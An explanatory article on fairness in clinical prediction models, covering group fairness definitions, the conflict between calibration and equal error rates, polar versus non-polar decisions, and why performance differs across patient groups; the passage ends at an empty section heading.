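# When to Equalise Clinical Prediction Models Across Patient Groups: Justifications, Counterfactual Fairness and Limits

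## Prediction models, patient groups and the main definitions of fairness

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's probability of having or developing an outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years or sepsis during a hospital stay. Doctors use these models to decide whom to treat, test or watch more closely, and health systems use them to decide who gets a limited service. A model that works well on average can still work less well for some groups, for example by missing more cases among women than among men or overstating the risk of one ethnic group. Researchers usually look for such gaps by race, ethnicity, sex, age or deprivation, which they call sensitive attributes. They have proposed formal definitions of equal treatment between groups, and methods for making a model meet them. Several of these definitions conflict, and changing a model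 to meet one can change which patients receive care.

### From a record to a risk, and from a risk to an action

Developers build a prediction model from the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. They choose the inputs and fit a weight to each, so that the model's predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. For a new patient, the model combines the recorded values into a total and converts it into a probability. In logistic regression, a common form, the total is a weighted sum z and the probability is 1/(1 + e^−z).

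Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, point out that this risk, unlike blood pressure, cannot be measured directly in a person. A model estimates it from the outcome rate among other people with similar features, so a model that uses different features may give the same person a very different risk.

The PREVENT equations (Predicting Risk of cardiovascular disease EVENTs) are a current example. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026), which replaced the 2018 cholesterol guideline in March, uses them to guide decisions about cholesterol-lowering drugs in people without known cardiovascular disease. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) lists their inputs, which do not include race: age, sex, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, blood pressure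 treatment, statin use, diabetes, smoking, body mass index and a measure of kidney function.

The main output is the risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Khan and Eaton list the action for each risk level in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. Below 3%, most patients get only lifestyle advice. From 3% to just under 5%, a statin is reasonable after a discussion between doctor and patient. A statin is recommended from 5%, and a high-intensity statin from 10%.

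Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) derive such thresholds from benefits and harms in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. In simplified form, let r be the patient's risk, B the gain from treating someone who would otherwise have the outcome, and H the harm of treating someone who would not. The expected gain from treatment is rB and the expected harm is (1 − r)H, so treatment is worthwhile when r ≥ H/(H + B). A threshold of 5% therefore suits a decision-maker who considers the gain from a useful treatment 19 times as large as the harm of a needless one. Net benefit, a measure of a model's clinical usefulness, weights false positives by the odds at the threshold, H/B. The derivation assumes that the risks are accurate and that B and H are the same for every patient.

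The formula and the threshold both affect who gets treatment. Diao and colleagues applied the old and new rules to survey data on 24,199 US adults aged 30 to 79. Replacing the older equations with PREVENT at the old threshold of 7.5% cut the number of adults taking or eligible for a statin by about 10.4 million nationally. Lowering the threshold to 5% restored about 7.4 million. With both changes, the share taking or eligible fell by 4.0 percentage points among men but rose by 0.6 points among women, and it fell by 4.3 points among Black adults and 1.5 points among White adults. We cannot tell from these figures alone whether the new rule is less fair, because the survey is cross-sectional and does not show who went on to have a heart attack.

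### Counting errors

When patients' outcomes are known, an evaluator can compare them with the model's flags. Suppose a hospital runs an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 100 patients from one group.

| | Develops sepsis | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| No alert | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose 20 of 100 patients have the outcome, and a model flags 16 of them and 16 of the other 80. The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags, here 16 of 80, or 20%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag, here 64 of 80, or 80%.

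Predictive values are calculated from the rows instead. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 16 of 32, or 50%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it, here 64 of 68, or about 94%. The true positive rate matters most to a patient developing sepsis. A nurse answering an alert does not yet know whether the patient has sepsis, so they need the positive predictive value to judge how seriously to take the alert.

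A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. Calibration describes these risks before anyone applies a threshold. Good calibration alone does not make a model useful. If 20 of 100 patients have the outcome, a model that gives all 100 a risk of 20% is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish the patients who have the outcome from those who don't.

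### Equality between groups, and between individuals

In the definitions, A is the sensitive attribute, and a and b are two of its groups. Y is 1 if the patient has the outcome and 0 if not, S is the predicted risk, and D is 1 if the model flags the patient. P(D = 1 | A = a) is the probability that the model flags a patient in group a.

**Demographic parity** holds when the model flags the same share of every group:

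P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to demographic parity. A model can satisfy it by selecting people accurately in one group and inaccurately in the other, as long as it selects the same share of each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect model wherever outcome rates differ between groups. If 20% of one group and 30% of another develop sepsis, an alert that made no mistakes would flag 20% of the first and 30% of the second. Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *What is Fair?*, report that health researchers seldom use demographic parity, because many diseases are more common in some groups than in others.

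**Equalised odds**, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in its place, holds when both the true and the false positive rate are the same in every group:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

A perfect model always passes this test. Gao and colleagues give the example of rapid COVID-19 screening in emergency departments, where an imbalance between patient groups in either type of error matters because missed cases lead to too little monitoring and false alarms lead to unnecessary tests.

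**Equal opportunity** keeps only the y = 1 part of the condition, so only the true positive rate must be equal across groups. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* applies it to UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infection in children, on the grounds that children with an infection should have the same chance of a high-risk result regardless of race.

**Equal calibration** holds when a given risk corresponds to the same observed frequency in every group:

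P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every risk s and every group a

Some authors require only that the observed frequency at each score be the same across groups, not that it equal s. This requirement is very weak. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that a score of one minus the true risk would satisfy it, even though that score ranks patients in reverse order of risk.

All four are group definitions. An auditor can check them with three columns of data (group, outcome, and prediction or flag) without knowing how the model works, but they constrain only averages. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed a definition for individuals, under which similar people must receive similar treatment. Formally, a model M, which may involve chance, assigns each person x a distribution over decisions. For every pair x and y, the distance between M(x) and M(y) may not exceed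 d(x, y), a measure of how much the two people differ for the task at hand. Someone has to supply d, and Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might do so and keep it open to public debate. Gao and colleagues note that medicine has no agreed measure of this kind. Counterfactual fairness also concerns individuals, but it compares a patient with the same patient as they would have been if their sensitive attribute had been different.

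Researchers who measure fairness mostly use group definitions. A systematic review, *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, covered 35 studies that tried to reduce bias. All 35 measured success with group metrics, and none used an individual one. Developers of mainstream models may not measure fairness at all. The scoping review *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined 45 high-impact articles from a November 2023 search on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, and none of the articles evaluated a fairness metric.

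### Why equal error rates and equal calibration conflict

The sepsis counts above match the first half of a worked example by Paulus and Kent. Their second group has an outcome rate of 30% instead of 20%. The table gives their example in whole patients, with 100 in each column, so the last column only approximately matches the first.

| | Group 1 | Group 2, same error rates | Group 2, same predictive values |
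|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| True positives | 16 | 24 | 27 |
| False positives | 16 | 14 | 27 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 63% | 50% |
| Outcome rate among unflagged patients | 6% | 10% | 7% |

A model with 80% sensitivity and specificity in both groups satisfies equalised odds. Flagged patients then have a 50% chance of the outcome in the first group and about 63% in the second, so a doctor who interprets alerts the same way for everyone will underestimate the risk to patients in the second group. For an alert to indicate the same risk in both groups, the hospital would have to flag more patients in the second group, which would raise that group's false positive rate from 20% to about 39%.

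Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of tools that predict reoffending, gives the equation behind these numbers. With p for the outcome rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

At a predictive value of 50% the middle term is 1. The first group's false positive rate is therefore 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, and the second's is 0.43 × 0.9, or 39%. If two groups have the same predictive value but different outcome rates, their true and false positive rates cannot both match.

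Equal opportunity is easier to combine with equal predictive value because it allows the false positive rate to differ between groups. If the second group's true positive rate is held at 80% and its predictive value at 50%, its false positive rate is 34%. But about 12% of its unflagged patients would then have the outcome, twice the proportion in the first group. The alert would also be worse at distinguishing patients in the second group who have the outcome from those who don't than in either of the table's versions for that group.

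The score in the example has only two levels, high and low, so equal calibration guarantees equal predictive values. Chouldechova notes that a score with more levels can be equally calibrated but have unequal predictive values at a threshold, since the flagged patients in one group may score further above it. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates remains, though. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in every group for people with the outcome, and the same average score in every group for people without it. They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal outcome rates.

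In a calibrated model, the average predicted risk in a group equals the group's outcome rate p. Let u be the average score of patients with the outcome and v that of patients without it. Then p = pu + (1 − p)v, which rearranges to p(1 − u) = (1 − p)v. Two groups with different values of p can therefore have the same u and v only if u = 1 and v = 0, which is perfect prediction. This holds for any method of producing the scores, including human judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can almost meet all three conditions (calibration, equal u and equal v) only if it is almost perfect or the groups have almost equal outcome rates.

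A gap in error rates is therefore weak evidence that a model is defective. Corbett-Davies and Goel stress that accurate risks and a single threshold will normally produce different error rates when the distribution of risk differs between groups. A calibrated model can also be defective, as the uninformative 20% score was. Paulus and Kent conclude that prioritising one criterion over another requires a value judgement, which may depend on the setting.

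### Causal graphs

Group definitions of fairness also do not account for why outcome rates differ. The second group's outcome rate of 30% might reflect more infection or closer testing that detects a larger share of infections, and the table of counts would be the same in either case. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that no test using only predictions, outcomes and group membership can always distinguish between situations that differ in their underlying structure and perhaps in their fairness.

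Researchers set out their assumptions about that structure in a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which others. An arrow asserts that an influence exists and gives its direction. It carries no information about size or shape, or about whether the influence is helpful or harmful. A simplified, hypothetical graph for deprivation and heart attacks could have these arrows:

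```
deprivation → smoking → heart attack
deprivation → heart attack
childhood diabetes → deprivation
childhood diabetes → heart attack
deprivation → in the hospital's data ← heart attack
```

Deprivation is the cause under study. The other variables' roles follow the definitions in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020). Smoking is a mediator because deprivation influences it and it influences the outcome, heart attacks. Childhood diabetes is a confounder because it causes both deprivation (through lower adult earnings, say) and heart attacks. It would link the two even if deprivation did not cause heart attacks.

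An analyst who wants to estimate the full effect of deprivation should adjust for childhood diabetes, which removes the misleading link. Also adjusting for smoking would remove part of the effect.

The last line of the graph is selection into the data. Suppose deprivation had no effect on heart attack risk, and 100 of 1,000 deprived people and 100 of 1,000 better-off people had a heart attack. Everyone who had a heart attack enters the hospital's data. Among those who did not, half of the better-off people have a record there, but only a quarter of the deprived people do, because they find it harder to get appointments. The data then contain 100 heart attacks among 550 better-off patients, or 18%, and 100 among 325 deprived patients, or 31%. A model trained on these records would estimate a large difference in risk between groups whose true rates were identical. Epidemiologists call presence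 in the data a collider, a variable with two or more arrows pointing into it. Restricting an analysis to one value of a collider can create associations like this one.

The quality of a causal graph depends on the knowledge used to draw it. Tennant and colleagues reviewed 234 health research articles that used causal graphs. Only 62% made a graph available, and none reported checking whether the graph was compatible with the data.

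If a hospital's sepsis alert performs differently in two patient groups, the hospital has to decide whether to equalise its performance and, if so, by which measure. In Paulus and Kent's second group, switching from equal error rates to equal predictive values finds three more cases per 100 patients but also causes 13 more false alarms. Whether patients in that group should want the change depends on what happens to them after an alert.

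## Does the decision set patients' interests against each other?

A sepsis alert that finds three more cases and causes 13 more false alarms may be worthwhile if a nurse simply checks each flagged patient. If the hospital uses the same alert to fill its last intensive care bed, giving the bed to one patient denies it to another. Paulus and Kent argue that fairness between groups is at issue only when patients' interests conflict, as they do over the bed.

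They call a prediction polar when the person being scored would always prefer the decision that follows from a score at one end of the scale. Borrowers want a high credit rating and defendants want a low score for reoffending, whether or not the score is accurate. A prediction is non-polar when the person has reason to want an accurate score but not specifically a high or low one.

### Three decisions

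A 55-year-old woman and her doctor might use the PREVENT equations to decide whether she should take a statin. If the equations overstate her risk, she may take a daily drug for little benefit. If they understate it, she may go without protection she would have wanted. The decision is non-polar because she and her doctor both want an accurate estimate, and her prescription doesn't stop anyone else from getting one.

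Patients do compete for places in care management programmes. In the programmes that Coots, Linn and colleagues describe in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, nurses, social workers and community health workers give extra support to patients with complex needs. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose who gets in. Many of the patients left out would also have benefited, and each of them would have been better off with a higher score. Paulus and Kent call such predictions "positively polar" and give organ transplants and intensive care as further examples.

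Suppose a hospital scores injured children for the risk of abuse and refers those with high scores to a child protection agency. Parents may experience an investigation as a punishment, so they want a low score. Paulus and Kent class this decision as negatively polar, along with involuntary commitment and quarantine. But the child is the patient, and a child who is being abused needs a high score, so the conflict is partly within the family. If false positives are more common in one group, more of its families face needless investigations, and if missed cases are more common, more of its children stay in danger.

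### Why an accurate model may be enough

Paulus and Kent base their argument on an account of justice they quote from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. On this account, questions of justice arise when people make claims that may conflict. When people share a purpose and only need to find the best way to achieve it, other values matter more. A patient and doctor discussing a statin share a purpose, and an accurate prediction helps them achieve it.

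Developers should correct bias in a model whether the decision is polar or non-polar. Paulus and Kent use "bias" for faults in a model's design, data or sampling that make it work less well in some groups, for example because the training data included too few of their members. For a non-polar decision, they think correcting these faults is enough, and that nobody has a further claim to equal error rates or equal rates of treatment.

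Lung cancer screening shows what can go wrong when a clinic equalises anyway. Coots and colleagues estimated the risks of participants in a large US screening trial and applied a recommended threshold of 2%. They treat this as the point where a CT scan's expected benefits equal its drawbacks, including complications from needless biopsies.

| Group | Share above 2% | Threshold that equalises screening rates | Share of cancers missed at 2% | Threshold that equalises missed cancers |
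|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 2.0% | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 2.6% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Asian | 35% | 1.2% | 28% | 1.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 1.2% | 44% | 1.1% |

To screen 62% of every group, a clinic would have to scan Asian and Hispanic people with risks between 1.2% and 2%, for whom the expected harm exceeds the benefit. It would also have to turn away Black people with risks between 2% and 2.6%, who could expect to benefit. Equalising the share of missed cancers at about 15% would cause similar losses. No group gains in expectation, because giving one person a needless scan doesn't give another person a useful one.

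The calculation assumes that the risk estimates are accurate in every group and that 2% is the right threshold for everyone. If the model underestimated risk for Hispanic people, a lower threshold for them could correct the error. A miss rate of 44% is therefore a good reason to check calibration in that group, even for someone who accepts Paulus and Kent's argument.

### When patients compete for a place

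Accuracy is less decisive when a service is scarce. *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) describes a case based on an example from University of Chicago Medicine. A hospital has few case managers to help prevent delays in discharge, so it builds a model to predict which inpatients could go home soonest so that it can send them the case managers. If living in a poor or mainly African American neighbourhood predicts a longer stay, the model will direct help to patients from richer, mainly white ones.

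Even if the predictions in this case were perfectly accurate, the allocation would still be open to objection. Better prediction could even make the problem worse. *Big Data Analytics and the Struggle for Equity in Health Care* warns that, as estimates of risk and benefit become more precise, health systems may direct limited resources to the groups with the best ratio of benefit to cost.

Paulus and Kent describe two remedies. One is to restrict the inputs by leaving out race and anything that merely stands in for it, and keeping only variables with a well-established causal link to the outcome. On this view, a lender may use income and credit history, even though both correlate with race, but may not use race itself, even if it would improve the predictions. The hospital in Rajkomar and colleagues' example would probably have to drop the postcode. The aim is to protect individuals from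 decisions that depend on their group, which US lawyers call anticlassification.

Restricting inputs is difficult with complex models, which can infer race from other variables. Rajkomar and colleagues do not recommend the method. They cite a model that identified patients' sex from photographs of the retina, which eye doctors cannot do. They also note that removing inputs may make predictions worse for everyone.

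The other remedy is to constrain the outputs. Developers choose the inputs freely, check which patients the model selects, and then adjust the result with a fairness constraint or with different thresholds for different groups. This serves antisubordination, the aim of reducing status inequality between groups.

Suppose a care programme has 50 places for 1,000 patients, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. Ranking by score gives 45 places to group A (5.6% of its members) and 5 to group B (2.5%). Giving both groups the same rate, 5%, would mean 40 places for group A and 10 for group B. Five patients in group A would lose their places to five in group B with lower scores. If the scores measure need accurately, the five who lose their places need the programme more than the five who replace them, but if the scores understate need in group B, the change may correct a mistake.

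The remedies can conflict, since a model that ignores group membership may still produce the 45–5 split, and moving to 40–10 usually requires taking group membership into account. Paulus and Kent want patients, clinicians, payers and legal experts to help decide how much disparity is tolerable. Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers may want some parity in the allocation of donor kidneys, even if a healthier Black patient then goes ahead of a sicker white one. They ask only that policymakers confront this trade-off directly.

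### The case for equalising more widely

Rajkomar and colleagues would apply fairness requirements to many decisions that Paulus and Kent would treat as non-polar. Rajkomar's group thinks health systems should use models to reduce existing health inequalities, as well as avoid adding to them. They propose three principles.

They consider equal outcomes the most important of these. The weak form requires a model to benefit both groups similarly, while the strong form requires it to benefit both and narrow any existing gap in their health. This could apply to statins as much as to transplants, since an accurate calculator that mostly helps people who are already healthier would widen the gap. But developers often can't know how a model will affect outcomes before a hospital uses it.

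Equal performance is easier to check in advance. Rajkomar and colleagues imagine an alert that warns staff when a patient may soon need intensive care. If it misses more cases among African American patients, staff who rely on it may overlook those cases. If more of its alerts for these patients are false, staff may learn to ignore the alerts. The second harm depends on how people respond to the alert, so a developer who checks only the accuracy of the predicted risks could miss it.

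The right measure depends on the harm. Rajkomar and colleagues favour equal true positive rates when the main danger is a missed case, equal specificity when a false positive could lead to harm such as an unnecessary biopsy, and equal positive predictive values when staff might discount alerts for one group. They note that lowering the threshold for one group finds more cases but also produces more false alarms, which staff may ignore. They also note that a developer can reach equalised odds by making the model less accurate for the better-served group.

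Equal allocation is a form of demographic parity in which each group receives a resource at the same rate, perhaps after adjusting for differences in illness. Rajkomar and colleagues defend it for cases where past decisions are a poor guide to need. Their example is a model that decides which patients with chest pain need a cardiac catheterisation team. If doctors used to send too few Black women for the procedure, a model trained on those decisions would repeat the pattern and still appear accurate. Calling the team at equal rates across groups could correct this, but it might also lead to more unnecessary procedures. Rajkomar and colleagues say the net effect on disparities is uncertain.

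Much of this is compatible with Paulus and Kent's view, since they would also want developers to fix a model trained on too few Black patients or on biased decisions. The disagreement is over models whose risk estimates are accurate in every group but whose errors or benefits still differ between groups. The equal-outcomes principle gives a hospital a reason to act in such cases, but it doesn't show that changing a threshold is the right action. In the lung cancer example, changing the threshold would have made things worse.

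Not every gap between groups deserves a response. Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, suggest that developers decide which ones do by asking whether the difference is statistically significant, how large it is, how many patients it affects and how serious the consequences are. A gap matters more where the condition is common in the affected group and less, in their view, where it reflects a real biological or clinical difference, though developers should still document the gap.

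Hoche and colleagues tested their framework on a model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care, using records from a hospital in Bern. They compared true positive rates because a missed failure can be fatal. For the same number of failures, the model missed about 23 more per 1,000 patients among men than among women. They judged this gap small and possibly acceptable. They also accepted a lower true positive rate for patients under 65, who are at less risk from a missed warning. The clear exception was neurological patients, for whom the model detected only 48% of failures. After they adjusted the definition of circulatory failure for this group, detection rose to 63%, with a small loss for respiratory patients.

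Hoche and colleagues deliberately set no numerical cut-offs, which leaves much to judgement. Others might not consider 23 more missed failures per 1,000 men a small difference.

Developers who decide to act must also choose a goal. Suppose an alert detects 80% of cases in one group and 60% in another. One change would bring the rates to 72% and 68%, and another to 85% and 70%. An egalitarian would choose the first because the gap is smaller. Someone following the maximin principle, which favours the option that is best for the worst-off group, would choose the second, which in this example detects more cases in both groups than the first. Hoche and colleagues lean towards maximin when the worse-off group is large or at high risk. They also say that, whatever the goal, a correction should not push the model below the normal standard of care.

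### What equal numbers can miss

Grote and Keeling, in *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice*, object that formal criteria don't explain what fairness in medicine should achieve. Two groups can become equal because one is worse off than before. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to the strength of those claims, and they argue that in medicine a claim comes from medical need. This account fits the distinction between polar and non-polar decisions fairly well, because scarcity is what prevents a health system from meeting every claim.

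They also distinguish an algorithm's output from the final decision. If a clinician knows about an algorithm's weakness and corrects for it, the patient may have no complaint. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) develops this point with a hypothetical example about diagnosing knee pain from X-rays. It assumes that a clinician is right for 70% of Black patients and 90% of white patients, and that an algorithm has the opposite pattern. If the clinician defers to the algorithm when only the algorithm is confident, accuracy could reach about 90% in both groups, provided that the clinician's and the algorithm's confidence levels are reliable guides to their accuracy. The example shows how an unequal algorithm could contribute to equal care.

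The reverse can happen too. Grote and Keeling cite a criminal justice experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's risk assessments tended to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. Grote and Keeling knew of no similar study in health care. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, in *When Your Only Tool Is A Hammer*, worry that a fairness correction can make a model seem objective, so that people mistake fair-looking predictions for fair outcomes. The systematic review *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* notes that a model can perform equally well across groups and still increase inequality if only well-resourced academic centres have it.

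Goodman, Goel and Cullen (2018), in *Machine Learning, Health Disparities, and Causal Reasoning*, put more weight on causes. They imagine an algorithm that spares cancer patients further treatment if they are likely to die soon, and that selects more patients from certain minorities. Stopping treatment may be appropriate if these patients' tumours resist it for genetic reasons, but would be unfair if their survival was poor because doctors had treated them badly in the past.

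Goodman and colleagues recommend randomised trials for algorithms whose workings are poorly understood. More people should be better off with the algorithm than without it, every identifiable group should benefit, and no group should be harmed for another's gain. For a scarce service, whether every group benefits depends on what the algorithm is compared with. Both groups in the 50-place example may gain compared with having no programme, but moving five places from group A to group B harms five people in group A compared with the original ranking.

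### Where the distinction is hard to apply

The same score can serve both kinds of decision. Paulus and Kent give the example of kidney function equations, which doctors use both to set drug doses and to prioritise patients for transplants. Coots and colleagues warn that getting more Black patients onto the transplant list by choosing an equation that underestimates kidney function could lead to overtreatment elsewhere. It would be safer to keep the estimate accurate and change the allocation rule.

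A high prediction can help a patient in one decision and harm the same patient in another. A patient who wants an intensive care bed may benefit from a high predicted risk of death if the hospital gives priority to the sickest. The same prediction could count against the patient later if doctors use it to decide that further treatment is futile.

Limited capacity can also turn a shared decision into rationing. Suppose 100 people have a lung cancer risk above 2%, but the clinic can scan only 60 of them. It ranks them by risk, and the lowest score to get a scan is 3%. Someone with a risk of 2.5% would now benefit from a higher score. When there were enough scans, understating a person's risk could harm only that person. Now, if the model gives someone with a true risk of 3.5% a score of 2.5%, their scan goes to someone else. If it understates the risks of a whole group, that group loses scans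 to other groups. A developer who looks only at the model would not notice that patients now compete for scans, because the model has not changed.

Polarity can be hard to see for other reasons. Calculators that estimate the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean are meant to inform a woman's choice. Coots and colleagues report a concern that these calculators led doctors to counsel women of different racial and ethnic groups differently. If a doctor discourages everyone with a low score, a woman who wants a vaginal birth has a reason to want a high one. Similarly, if an insurer paid for statins only above a certain risk, patients who wanted statins would have a reason to want a high score.

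Someone classifying a new case can ask these questions, and should ask them again when the model moves to another hospital or its capacity changes:

1. What happens to patients above the threshold, and what happens to those below it? The answer should describe actual practice, including what insurers and managers do with the score.
2. Would patients ever prefer an inaccurate score? If they would all want it to be wrong in the same direction, the decision is polar.
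3. Does selecting one patient mean that another loses a place or waits longer? If so, the decision involves rationing, even if the guideline describes it as a shared choice.
4. Can the patient refuse what follows? If not, a high score may be a burden, and false positives need particular attention.
5. Is the person with an interest in the score also the person whom the decision should protect? In child protection they may be different people, and an evaluator has to count the harm to each.
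6. Does anyone use the score for another decision? If so, each use needs its own answer to the questions above, and a correction made for one use needs checking against the others.

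## Why a model performs differently across groups

A performance gap between groups can come from real differences in risk or from faults in the data, and correcting for the wrong cause can do harm. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks from blood pressure alone. In both groups, the risk is 30% with high blood pressure and 10% without, and the model predicts these risks correctly. Doctors treat anyone whose risk is above 20%, so the model flags everyone with high blood pressure. Half of group A has high blood pressure, compared with a fifth of group B.

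| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure (flagged) | 500 | 200 |
| Heart attacks among them | 150 | 60 |
| Normal blood pressure (not flagged) | 500 | 800 |
| Heart attacks among them | 50 | 80 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 43% |
| False positive rate | 44% | 16% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% |

The model finds 75% of the heart attacks in group A and 43% of those in group B, though every predicted risk is correct. Group B has so many people with normal blood pressure that most of its heart attacks occur among them.

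As in the lung cancer example, equalising the rates would do harm. Doctors would have to either treat another 450 people whose risk is only 10%, which would raise group B's rate to 75%, or leave about 214 people with a 30% risk untreated, which would lower group A's rate to 43%. When a gap has this cause and treatment is not scarce, the hospital should keep the threshold as it is. It may still want to ask why high blood pressure is so common in group A.

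### What the best possible model would achieve

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, extend this reasoning to other kinds of difference between groups. They consider a model that has unlimited, representative data and makes the best possible use of its inputs. If it still performs unequally across groups, poor modelling cannot be the cause. They assume that the goal is accurate prediction for every group, which fits a decision about statins better than the allocation of intensive care beds.

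Groups can differ in four simple ways. In two of them, the inputs help cause the outcome, as blood pressure helps cause heart attacks. In the other two, the disease causes the inputs, as pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray.

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs have a different distribution in each group, but the same inputs carry the same risk. The blood pressure example is a case of this.
- **Outcome shift:** the inputs have the same distribution, but the same inputs carry a different risk. This could happen if smoking were more common in one group and the model had no data on it.
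- **Label shift:** the disease is more common in one group, but it looks the same in everyone who has it.
- **Presentation shift:** the disease is equally common but looks different. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of chest X-rays from a group whose members tend to get their diagnosis late, so that the same condition appears more severe.

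In each of these cases, Pfohl and colleagues assume that some unobserved factor, such as living conditions, varies between the groups. They do not treat race or sex as a direct cause of the inputs or the outcome. Real groups often differ in several ways at once.

The table shows when the best possible model is certain to meet two of the fairness criteria. "No" means that the criterion may fail.

| | Equal calibration, group not an input | Equal calibration, group an input | Equalised odds, group not an input | Equalised odds, group an input |
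|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presentation shift | No | Yes | No | No |

Label shift is the only case in which the best model is sure to satisfy equalised odds. If sepsis produces the same signs in both groups, any score based only on those signs, good or bad, has the same distribution in each group among patients with sepsis, and also among patients without it. But the same signs indicate a higher risk in the group where sepsis is more common, so the alert in the earlier sepsis example had predictive values of 50% and 63% despite equal error rates. Adding group membership to the model would correct the risks but make the error rates unequal.

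In each of the four settings, even the best model may perform better on average for some groups than for others. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness even when the data represent the population well. In the blood pressure example, an evaluator who demanded equal performance would reject the only rule that treats everyone above 20% and nobody below.

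### Comparing similar patients

An evaluator can test whether a known difference between the groups explains a gap in performance. Pfohl and colleagues do this by weighting the whole population to resemble one of the groups. The evaluator picks a control variable, which can be the inputs, the outcome or the predicted risk, and weights each patient by the probability that someone with their value of that variable belongs to the group. If the model's performance in the weighted population matches its actual performance in the group, the control variable explains the gap.

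Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each. Of the 700 people with high blood pressure, 200 are in group B, so each of the 700 gets a weight of 200/700. Of the 1,300 with normal blood pressure, 800 are in group B, so each of the 1,300 gets a weight of 800/1,300. The 210 heart attacks among people with high blood pressure then count as 60, and the 130 among the rest count as 80. The weighted true positive rate is 60/140, or 43%, the same as in group B, so blood pressure explains the whole gap.

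The right control variable depends on how the groups differ. Controlling for the inputs works under covariate shift, and controlling for the outcome works under label shift if the model does not use group membership. Controlling for the predicted risk tests whether patients with the same score have the same actual risk in every group. A model that makes the best use of its inputs and group membership will pass that test in all four settings.

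A bad model can also pass these tests. If the model wrongly flagged only people with normal blood pressure, its true positive rates would be 25% in group A and 57% in group B, and weighting by blood pressure would again explain the whole gap. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the method can't always separate poor fit from real differences between groups, so an evaluator should also check ordinary performance.

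The method was tested on Californian census data from 2013 to 2018, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. For income, differences in the inputs explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups, and adding group membership improved predictions only slightly. For insurance, differences in the inputs generally did not explain the gaps, and adding group membership improved predictions for nearly every group. Neither task is clinical, and nobody knows the true causal graph for either.

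In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) evaluate their model for predicting which patients will still be using opioids long after surgery. They use the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.93 in Black patients and 0.86 in White patients, although Black patients made up less than 5% of the sample.

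Black patients in the study varied more in their predicted risk, and patients who differ more are easier to rank. When Ladhania and colleagues matched each Black patient to one or two similar White patients, the AUC in the matched White patients rose to between 0.88 and 0.89. The remaining difference was no longer statistically significant, but matching also shrank the sample, which makes significance harder to reach. The results suggest that the mix of patients explains part of the gap in AUC. They don't show how that mix arose, though Ladhania and colleagues suspect unequal care. A hospital that saw only the original figures might have concluded that the model served Black patients especially well.

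Differences in how common the outcome is can also distort a comparison between groups. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) separates this effect from differences in the model's own performance and finds that the effect is large in a public sample of intensive care records.

### Too few patients from a group

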